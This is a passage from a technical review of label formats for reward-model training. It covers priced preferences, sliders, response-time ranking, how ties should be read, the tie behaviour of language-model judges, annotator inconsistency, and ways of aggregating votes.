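The comparison favours CDPO, however, because CDPO was trained to predict these sums and DPO was not. Squared error also penalises a model for using a different scale. A model whose gaps were exactly twice the stated sums would have the same error as one that predicted zero for every pair, even though it predicted the relative strength of every preference correctly. Whitfill and Slocum reduced this problem by rescaling the sums to have the spread expected under the Bradley–Terry model. Measuring the correlation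 between predicted gaps and stated sums instead would have avoided it.

They also object that the Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution of prices, while the observed distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails. But the model's logistic curve describes the noise in judgements of a single pair, and the distribution of gaps across a dataset depends on which pairs it contains, so the mismatch isn't evidence against the model.

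The prices may also be unreliable, because annotators did not actually pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were not very different. Exaggeration by a constant factor would do no harm, because they divide each annotator's sums by that annotator's standard deviation. But people may exaggerate more about some things than others, for example by naming a large sum for medical safety because it seems the responsible answer.

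The method also assumes that utility is linear in money. That is plausible for small improvements, but an annotator earning about $15 an hour can't offer much to avoid a lethal dose, so this scale has a ceiling too. For some of the labels, annotators valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money.

Dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation can erase the trade-offs the prices were meant to record. Suppose two annotators have identical preferences, but one receives mostly medical questions and the other mostly questions about wording, so their prices have standard deviations of $20 and $2. After the division, a medical correction priced at $20 and a change of wording priced at $2 both count as 1. Giving each annotator a random mix of pairs would prevent this.

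Each training pair had only one annotator. On a small separate set where annotators overlapped, they agreed about 67% of the time.

### Training on prices

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators chose and priced the answers, then said which model they preferred overall. With so few prompts, DPO in effect picks the model with more wins, and CDPO picks the one with the larger total price. CDPO picked a model the annotator liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. The two methods picked the same model in all but 48 cases.

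This is good evidence that people's prices fit their overall judgements, though somewhat weaker than it appears from the numbers, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards. CDPO was trained on the exact gaps between rewards, and DPO only on the signs of those gaps. CDPO's policy earned a 50% higher average reward, and after 2,000 steps it was already ahead of DPO's policy after 14,000. This shows how useful perfect measurements of strength would be, but the prices people give are much noisier.

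The third experiment used the human prices to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the right answer on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
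| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO does better on the expensive pairs and worse on style, as its supporters would expect, but neither method is much better than guessing on the held-out pairs overall. The results also depend heavily on β, which was 0.1 here. At 0.01, CDPO's unweighted accuracy rises to 65% while DPO's is 50%, and at 0.25 both fall to 34%, well below chance. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as 55% more wins, but the difference is about ten of the 500 prompts, which is small enough to be due to chance.

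### Sliders for robots

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues had already tried continuous labels in robotics, without money. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), they showed people two robot movements with a slider between them. The centre meant no preference, and the ends, at −1 and 1, meant a strong preference for one movement or the other.

In their model, the reward of a movement is a weighted sum of features such as speed and height, and the robot has to learn the weights. Let D be the reward gap at which a person pushes the slider all the way. Then

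slider position = d/D, limited to between −1 and 1, plus normal noise

The interface rounds the position to the nearest step. People have different values of D, so the robot estimates D along with the weights.

Suppose the first movement is 2 units faster and 1 unit higher than the second, so that d = 2w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on speed and height. If a person chooses the first movement, the robot learns that 2w₁ + w₂ is positive, which rules out half the possible weights. If the person instead sets the slider to 0.5 and there is no noise, the robot learns that 2w₁ + w₂ = 0.5D. Wilde and colleagues prove that in this noiseless case, the worst-case error is never higher with the slider than with a forced choice.

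Wilde and colleagues mainly compared the slider with a three-valued label, because forced choice did slightly worse in simulation. After 20 questions about simulated driving, the slider improved the match between the learned and true weights by about 0.1, on a measure where 1 is perfect. However, the simulated three-valued label was probably weaker than a real one. They produced it by setting the slider's step to 1, so the simulated person answered "no preference" whenever the gap was below about half of D. Most people would notice smaller differences.

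They then asked people to teach a robot to serve a drink. The robot asked random questions in one study, with 18 participants, and questions chosen to be informative in another, with 14. Participants answered ten questions in each format.

| Measure | Random: slider | Random: three-valued | Informative: slider | Informative: three-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of ten new slider answers (higher is better) | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
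| Rating of the robot's final movement, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of answering, out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Slider answers predicted new answers much better than three-valued ones did, even in a smaller check that mixed both kinds of question. But participants found the slider harder to use, and their ratings of the final movement didn't differ significantly between the two formats. Wilde and colleagues suggest the task was too easy, since ten answers in either format were enough to find a movement people liked. The slider's extra information may matter more when a robot has to compare mediocre movements as well as find the best one.

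Slider answers are also noisy. Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise at 0.35, based on a pilot with three people. With that much noise, someone who mildly prefers the first movement and means to answer 0.2 would put the slider on the wrong side of the centre about 28% of the time.

### Inferring strength from response times

Developers may be able to measure strength without asking for it. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, and software can record how long they take. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up noisily, at an average rate proportional to the reward gap, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. In its simplest version, suitably scaled, the choice rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the average decision time is proportional to

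tanh(d/2) / d

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

| Reward gap | Choice rate | Average decision time, relative to a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

As the gap in preference between two texts widens, decision times continue to fall after choice rates have almost stopped changing, so they could in principle distinguish large gaps that forced choices can't. But decision times also depend on how fast the annotator is and how long the texts take to read.

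*ResponseRank* handles these differences by using only the order of response times, and only among similar comparisons:

1. Put the comparisons into groups within which times should be comparable, such as those judged by one annotator.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest, and write each with the preferred answer first.
3. Add an anchor with a fixed gap of 0 at the bottom of each ranking.
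4. Train the reward model so that its reward gaps reproduce the rankings.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It fills a ranking from the top, and each remaining item has a chance of coming next in proportion to e raised to its score, here the reward gap. Suppose an annotator took 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another, and the reward model currently gives them gaps of 1.7 and 0.5. The probability of the observed ranking is

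e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.67 × 0.62 = 0.42

If the second comparison had been the faster one, the probability would be 0.17, and training would push the two gaps towards the opposite order. The anchor keeps the gaps positive, so preferred answers get higher rewards.

When a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes e^d / (e^d + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry probability. Developers can therefore mix comparisons with and without response times.

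### How well ResponseRank works

In simulations with 50 training pairs, ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. When simulated people chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, using their response times raised accuracy on new pairs from 76.9% to 80.8% and the correlation between true and estimated gap sizes from 0.53 to 0.68. The improvements were smaller with the drift-diffusion model, whose response times were noisier.

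Grouping was essential. When the researchers ranked fast and slow annotators together, accuracy fell to 71.0%, lower than when they ignored response times.

Response times did not help on real text. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref using several signals of preference strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
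|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Response time did no better than a random order. Its correlation with agreement among annotators was −0.05, while its correlation with the length of the text was 0.47 for a typical annotator. The recorded time also included the time MultiPref's annotators spent writing justifications and answering other questions about each pair. A simpler task might give more useful times, but with long answers, reading will probably still take much longer than deciding.

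Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. With it, ResponseRank matched the final Bradley–Terry score using about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four annotators per pair, so the smaller dataset required 2.8 times as many judgements as the full dataset would with one annotator per pair. The method saves money only if a developer already has several judgements of each pair, or if new pairs cost much more than extra judgements.

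### Asking which comparison is easier

*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach. Annotators see two pairs of robot movements and choose the pair that is easier to tell apart. They then say which movement in that pair they prefer. If the easier pair has the wider reward gap, the first answer shows which gap is wider, and the second shows which movement in that pair has the higher reward. Annotators never have to give a numerical rating or judge the harder pair.

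Such questions also avoid the limitation in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, which covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed in 1955 that, under reasonable assumptions, a complete ordering of the differences between options determines their utilities up to a constant and a choice of unit. A developer could in principle learn how to weigh improvements on one prompt against improvements on another by asking which of two improvements is larger, without using money or a slider.

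Feng and colleagues report faster learning and easier questions on robot control benchmarks. Their method depends on ease reflecting the size of the gap, though, and this isn't always true. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), a study in economics, models the ease of a comparison as

ease = difference in value / dissimilarity of the options' features

Suppose two answers are identical except that one has a typing error. If the gap is 1 and the dissimilarity is 0.5, the ease is 2. Two very different poems might have a gap of 3 and a dissimilarity of 6, so the ease is only 0.5. An annotator would be right to call the first pair easier, but the reward model would learn from this that the first pair has the wider gap, which is false.

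Response times and choice frequencies have the same weakness, because people also choose quickly and almost unanimously when a comparison is easy. Repeated choices can reveal the problem. According to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), models in which only the utility gap matters imply strong stochastic transitivity, while many models in which similarity also affects difficulty imply only a moderate version. If people usually choose A over B and B over C, the strong version requires the rate at which they choose A over C to be at least the higher of those two rates, while the moderate version requires only that it be at least the lower.

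### Continuous and three-valued labels compared

A continuous label can carry more information than a three-valued one, but how much more depends on the size of the gap. The table gives the number of judgements needed to estimate a gap to within about 0.5. The figures hold if the end of the slider stands for a gap of 10, the slider's noise has a standard deviation of 0.35, as in the robot study, and errors average out across judgements.

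| Reward gap | Forced choice | Three-valued label (θ = 5) | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 200 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 500 | 200 |
| 8 | 48,000 | 9,600 | 210 |

The slider is much better for large gaps and worse for small ones. If the end of the slider represented a gap of 5 instead, about 50 judgements would be enough for a gap of 1, but annotators would give the same answer to every gap above 5. A slider therefore suits a developer who worries about dangerous errors, while a "no preference" option is enough for a developer who mainly wants to avoid training on trivial differences.

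Participants in both robot studies rated three-valued labels easier than the slider, and people can often be sure which option is better without knowing by how much. In *DAPPER* (2025), another robot study, people called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, and none once the difference was large enough. With a slider, they would have had to choose a position even for the pairs they couldn't tell apart. Pricing seems to take little extra time, about 6–10%, but that estimate comes from annotators' own impressions.

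Neither three-valued labels nor sliders make different people's answers directly comparable. With three-valued labels, the developer needs a threshold for each person, such as the one in Luce's model, which *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also uses. With a slider, the developer has to estimate where each person's scale ends and assume that the positions in between are evenly spaced. If people give prices instead, the developer replaces the assumption of even spacing with the assumption that money means the same to everyone after rescaling.

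A wrong threshold mostly affects nearly tied pairs, because people give the same answer to a clear win whether their threshold is high or low. An error in the scale, however, affects every pair and most distorts the large gaps that developers collect continuous labels to measure. ResponseRank keeps only the order within one annotator's answers. This approach would also work for prices and slider positions and remove the need for a common scale, but it would discard the information that one improvement was worth 500 times as much as another.

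## Whether ties and strength ratings mean what the models assume

The models for richer labels all treat a tie as a sign of a small reward gap, and a "much better" rating or a high price as a sign of a large one. But annotators may click "no preference" because both answers are right, because both are useless, because one is more accurate and the other clearer, or because they want to finish early.

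Tie formulas and labels of one half both pull the reward gap towards zero. Whether that is right depends on the annotator's reason.

| Reason for the tie | Actual reward gap | Effect of pulling the gap towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | about 0 | correct |
| The question is easy and both answers are right | about 0 | correct for the answers, but little evidence about the models that wrote them |
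| Both answers are bad | unknown | may equate a dangerous answer with an unhelpful one |
| The answers are incomparable | positive on one quality, negative on another | hides the conflict |
| The annotator can't tell | unknown, possibly large | shrinks a real gap |
| The annotator didn't try | unknown, possibly large | shrinks a real gap |

### Draws on easy questions

Public chatbot contests produce many ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots: 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on chatbots that search the web and 30,000 on models that also accept images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties.

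Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption with four systems: Elo and Glicko-2, which come from chess, TrueSkill, which Microsoft built for matching Xbox players, and an online version of Bradley–Terry. They went through the votes in chronological order and predicted each result, including draws, from the ratings at that point. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws.

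Ignoring draws improved prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. With Bradley–Terry on the search votes, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using less data. Elo improved most, and TrueSkill, which already has a threshold for draws much like Glenn and David's, improved least.

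To find out what causes draws, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Most other ratings made no significant difference. The gap between the two models' strength ratings hardly mattered. In the tenth of contests with the widest gaps, draws were 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely as in the rest.

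Tang and colleagues conclude that draws depend more on the question than on how evenly the models are matched. The evidence about easy questions supports this, but the evidence about rating gaps is weaker than it looks, because most of the gaps were small. In the text votes, the higher-rated model won about 61% of the contests that weren't draws, which corresponds to a typical Bradley–Terry gap of only 0.45. If equal models draw 35% of the time, Davidson's formula and Rao and Kupper's both predict about 34% draws at a gap of 0.45. At a gap of 1, they predict 32% and 28% respectively. A tie formula could therefore be right and still produce a pattern close to the one in the data.

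The finding matters most for ranking whole models. If two chatbots both name the capital of France correctly, the draw is almost no evidence of which would write the better legal brief. A ranking could account for this by multiplying the difference between the models' ratings by a number set for each question, close to zero for easy ones.

A reward model scores single answers, so it doesn't have this problem. The two answers about France are equally good, and the reward model should learn a gap of zero between their scores. So Tang and colleagues' result is no reason to discard ties when training a reward model. The result also doesn't show how many of the draws were between equally good answers, because voters could have declared a draw for any of the reasons in the table.

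### Two bad answers and two acceptable ones

Voters sometimes record a draw because they think both answers are bad. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports on 5,103 single-question contests from Search Arena, the web-search version of Chatbot Arena. Voters called 20.5% of them ties between good answers and marked both answers as bad in another 11.4%, which is more than a third of all draws. Voters who reject both answers haven't said that the answers are equally bad, so a developer who merges the two kinds of draw will train on judgements of equality that those voters didn't make.

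In the opposite case, both answers are acceptable. Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that a forced choice can create an artificial winner. If annotators have to pick one date, the data will always mark one answer as better and the other as worse, and the labels won't show that people accepted both.

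Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. In 70.1% of the 321 sets of judgements, the participant accepted more than one answer. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority.

Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% as a hidden consensus that picking a single winner would discard. However, participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and even if everyone had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some of the losing answers had merit. One person accepted an answer about a village proverb because it explained the proverb as a gentle invitation, not an insult. But the paper gives only a few such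 examples.

Accepting two answers is also compatible with strongly preferring one of them. The participants never had to choose, so the study can't show how many of them would have found the choice arbitrary. It does show that acceptability and preference are different questions, and a developer can ask both. One way to use the extra answers is to treat "acceptable" as a comparison with a fixed bar c:

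P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − c)))

Two bad answers then both get rewards below c, and two good ones get rewards above it, whatever the gap between them. Ordinary comparisons can't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

### Incomparable answers

Suppose one answer to a medical question is more accurate and the other is much easier to understand. An annotator who can't decide between them might answer "no preference", even though the answers aren't equally good. If they were, correcting a noticeable mistake in one would make it the better answer. If they are incomparable, the annotator will probably still be unable to choose after the correction.

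Christiano and colleagues left out the pairs that people said they couldn't compare. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, instead treat "incomparable" as a fourth label, alongside preferred, inverse and indifferent. They note that people may choose this label because the request is ambiguous, because they are confused, or because the options conflict, but their model covers only conflict.

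They give each option a separate reward for each objective, such as accuracy and clarity. Let a be the first answer's lead in accuracy and b its lead in clarity. A sensible model should then satisfy four conditions:

- If a and b are both very large, "preferred" is the most likely label.
- If both are very negative, "inverse" is.
- If both are zero, "indifferent" is.
- If one is very large and the other very negative, "incomparable" is.

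The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the reward gap, so a search that always moves downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can meet all four conditions and keep a convex loss for every label. With two objectives, for example, "incomparable" should be likely both when a = 10 and b = −10 and when a = −10 and b = 10. Halfway between these cases, a and b are both zero, and a convex loss there can't be higher than the average of the losses at the two ends. So if the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 80% at both ends, it must also give it at least 80% for two identical answers, where the label should be "indifferent".

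They propose a model that accepts this cost. With two objectives, each label gets a score:

first preferred: (a + b) / 2

second preferred: −(a + b) / 2

indifferent: α

incomparable: γ · |a − b| / √2 + β

The probability of a label is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four labels. α and β set how readily the annotator uses "indifferent" and "incomparable", and γ sets how strongly a conflict pushes them towards "incomparable". With a single objective and no "incomparable" label, the model becomes Davidson's. Removing "indifferent" as well gives Bradley–Terry. The table uses invented settings of α = 1, β = −1 and γ = 0.7.

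| Lead in accuracy, lead in clarity | First | Second | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 20% | 20% | 53% | 7% |
| 4, 4 | 95% | under 0.1% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 4, −1 | 38% | 2% | 23% | 37% |
| 4, −4 | 4% | 4% | 11% | 80% |

The leads add up to zero in both the first and last rows, so a model with a single reward would treat these two pairs the same, even though the four labels clearly distinguish them.

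The loss of convexity matters less for chatbots than the theorem might suggest, because developers already train reward models with the ordinary loss, which isn't convex in a neural network's weights either. The limit on what can be inferred from the labels is more serious. Drago and colleagues show that, with two objectives, perfect data determine the total reward but not which objective is which. The data also determine the amount of conflict only up to a scale. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards fit equally well. Their only experiment is a small simulated grid world, so nobody yet knows how consistently people would separate "incomparable" from "indifferent".

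### Doubt and lack of effort

An annotator who doesn't know any tax law may be unable to tell two answers about tax apart, even if one would cost the reader thousands of pounds. Ties like this depend on the annotator as well as on the answers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's overall ranking. The paper concludes that too many ties hide real differences in quality. The correlation could arise because some experts were unsure, were lazy, or needed to see a larger difference before choosing a winner.

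Annotators also disagree more often about whether to call a tie than about which answer is better. In Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, five annotators judged the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the disagreements between two annotators, one had declared a tie and the other had picked a winner.

Contradictions are an unreliable sign of careless ties, because what counts as a contradiction depends on what a tie means. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, extends a classic measure that counts inconsistent sets of three comparisons. If someone ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, the measure counts this as an inconsistency. That is correct if a tie means exact equality, but Luce's coffee drinker, who can't taste small differences, regularly gives such answers, and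 so might someone who finds B incomparable with both A and C. A developer who removed annotators for this pattern would lose some careful ones.

### Ties from language-model judges

Language models tend to avoid ties when they compare answers directly. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, judge the 5,103 Search Arena contests. It called 4.25% of them ties, while voters chose one of the two kinds of draw in 32%. It also picked the opposite winner from the voter in 1,102 contests, compared with 817 for a simpler method that counted the relevant facts in each answer and declared a tie when the scores were close.

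Some of this reluctance probably came from the instructions. The prompt told GPT-4.1 to declare a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Voters had no such rule and could call two quite different answers equally good. The prompt also had no separate option for two bad answers.

The tie rate can depend far more on the format than on the answers. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, six newer judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and between 22% and 42% of pairs got equal scores, while the human annotators tied 23%. When the same judges compared other pairs with a prompt that didn't mention ties, they declared 7 ties in 75,766 verdicts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tried both formats on the same 7,000 pairs and found equal scores for about 67% of them, but ties for only 3.9% in direct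 comparison.

Whether the scores or the comparisons are right depends on the pairs. The 2026 paper found that direct comparison recovered real differences that the coarse scores had hidden. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used answers matched for quality, and judges comparing them directly still picked a winner, while the answers often got equal scores when rated separately.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, argues that judges overstate differences when they have to choose. Two small OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. The models disagreed with their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time, and their average scores for the two sets of answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10. But each model gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least 8 of the 29 pairs. Chance can't explain that, so a small difference in scores doesn't always mean a judge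 is guessing.

Judges' ties can also come from doubt. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that models comparing search results declared more ties as the results became harder to tell apart, even though one was still better, but rarely preferred the worse one. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore interprets ties differently for different pairs. A tie means the judge ignored the citations if two answers have the same content and only one has citations, but it means the judge missed a real difference if one answer is moderately better. A developer who wants to train on a judge's ties needs test pairs of both kinds.

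### Whether people repeat their strength ratings

Annotators may not repeat a choice, even one they rated as strong. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). They did so for 34 of the 46 pairs they had first graded "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better" (58.6%).

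The order is what we would expect if the grades were meaningful, but the sample is too small to be sure that the order is real. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, even if we ignore that all the judgements came from ten people.

The retest can also give a rough idea of how large a gap each grade represents. If someone picks the favoured answer with probability p on each occasion, the two choices agree with probability

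p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p and applying the Bradley–Terry formula gives the last two columns.

| First grade | Same direction after three days | Implied p | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 58.6% | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| Much better | 73.9% | 0.85 | 1.7 |

Apple's soft labels for these grades were 0.75 and 0.95. A p of 0.95 would mean that "much better" choices keep their direction 90% of the time, well above the 74% here. The comparison is only approximate, because participants in the study were judging which answer they would like to receive, which is probably less stable than judging correctness. A change to "about the same" also counts as a failure in the retest, so the true gaps may be larger. Still, the comparison suggests that developers should measure what their grades mean before assigning numbers to them.

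The researchers decided that the "slightly better" labels were too unreliable and kept only the 291 "much better" pairs, out of 673 with a preference. This wasted data, because a label that is right 71% of the time still contains information. A loss that used soft labels, or gave these labels smaller weights, could have used that information.

People can be much more consistent when they describe texts than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point. The five-point format alone therefore doesn't explain why preference ratings are inconsistent, although a one-point move on a preference scale can turn "slightly better" into a tie.

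### Answers without a stable preference behind them

Noise models assume that a person has a preference and reports it imperfectly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that often there is no preference to report. They draw on Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random between surveys. Converse used the term "non-attitudes" for these answers, which people gave because they had been asked.

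People form other preferences while answering the question. The psychologist Paul Slovic called these constructed preferences. Someone asked whether a neutral answer about a celebrity is good may think first of its fairness on one day and its evasiveness on another. The person cares about both, but the rating depends on which one comes to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for telling stable preferences from the rest:

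- Show the same item again later.
- Reword it without changing the meaning.
- Change the order of presentation.
- Ask about several items that involve the same value.

None of these would catch an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

They applied the first two checks to existing datasets. In PRISM, where people from many countries rated chatbots' answers, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in the dataset.

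In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of annotators had rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But the difference may partly reflect the upper limit of the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency will favour such people whether or not they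 judge well. These results don't show whether the verdicts were more accurate before or after filtering, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

All these data are ratings of single items, not comparisons. A rating can change because the person's standard has moved, but such a shift cancels out when they compare two answers at once, so the "Hello" ratings don't show whether that person would reverse a choice between two greetings.

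The usual reply is that a random preference is just a weak one. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a model can learn a modest gap in favour of A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but say that it fails when there is no preference or when the variation follows the wording or the order. For forced choices, variation that follows the wording or the order matters more, because people's guesses are often biased. Fair guesses would, over many pairs, teach the model a gap of zero, which is about right for people who don't care. As an example of biased choice, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

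Wu's own experiment tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people compared chatbot answers and then explained their decisions. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They didn't object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This is strong evidence that written reasons don't prove a firm preference, but weaker evidence that the original choices were arbitrary, because people may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, or notice the switch and say nothing. Some of the explanations did fit the original choice.

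People can reverse their preference between two options depending on how they are asked. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people would choose a bet with a good chance of a small win over a long shot with a bigger prize, and then put a higher price on the long shot. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found similar conflicts between ratings and rankings of chatbots' answers. In one case, the annotators who ranked the answers chose the denser one and called the other dull, although the other had higher ratings. Comparing two answers side by side makes their differences more noticeable, so annotators can give more weight to style.

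These preference reversals are a problem for any method that combines a choice with a separately stated strength. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators avoided open contradictions because they chose first and then priced the improvement. But if people attend to different things when they choose and when they price, the price may not measure the strength of the choice.

### Consequences for the four label formats

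A forced choice records every kind of tie as a win. Developers who use forced choices should randomise the order of the answers and avoid tie-breaking rules based on length, so that arbitrary choices don't all favour the same kind of answer. Repeating a few hundred pairs would show how many of the choices are arbitrary.

For three-valued labels, the easiest improvement is to split the middle option into "equally good", "both bad" and "can't decide". Only "equally good" clearly justifies training the two rewards to be closer together. "Both bad" is evidence that both rewards are low. Annotators may choose "can't decide" because they see conflicting considerations or because they don't know enough to judge. Until a short follow-up question separates these cases, leaving those pairs out is safer than treating them as equal.

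Graded labels can plausibly be treated as ordered, and "much better" is more dependable than "slightly better", but there is little support for the fixed numbers that developers attach to them. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds from the labels, but a retest is still needed because a model can fit grades that the annotators wouldn't give again.

Continuous labels depend most on stable answers, because training uses the number itself. Suppose an annotator would pay $5 for the better of two answers but picks the wrong one 15% of the time, at the same price. The average label is then 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 5 = $3.50, and any single label has a 15% chance of favouring the worse answer by the full $5. No published study has retested Whitfill and Slocum's prices or Wilde and colleagues' slider positions in the way the grades were retested. The evidence from 0–100 ratings is a reason to retest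 these numbers before trusting them, but not yet a reason to reject them.

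## One verdict per pair or the full spread of answers

Careful annotators with stable preferences still disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets and found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

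Some developers assume that each pair has a right answer and that the dissenters got it wrong. The label should then be the best guess at that answer, and the guess becomes more certain with more annotators. Others think that people want different things. The reward model should then learn the split between them, and asking more people only measures that split more precisely.

With a small panel, these assumptions can lead to similar labels. Suppose five annotators split 3 to 2 in favour of answer A. If each of them is right 70% of the time, A has a 70% chance of being the right answer, and its share of the votes is 60%. With fifty annotators and a split of 30 to 20, the odds that A is right rise to about 4,800 to 1, but its share of the votes is still 60%.

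### Majority vote and weighted votes

Majority vote is the usual way to get a single verdict. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time.

The rule counts every annotator equally, which is a mistake when some are much better than others. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, worked on medical scans, where novices who make the same mistake can outvote the one real expert. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time prefers A, and two who are right 60% of the time prefer B. The majority says B. But if neither answer was more likely to be right beforehand, the odds are

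A : B = (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) : (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 : 0.036 = 4 : 1

A therefore has an 80% chance of being right. Over many pairs, a majority vote of these three people would be right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask only the best annotator.

The best rule gives each vote a weight of log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the annotator's reliability, the chance that they are right. The weights here are 2.2 for the good annotator and 0.41 for each of the others, so it takes six of the weaker annotators to outvote the good one. Someone who guesses gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.2, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

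### Estimating reliability without known answers

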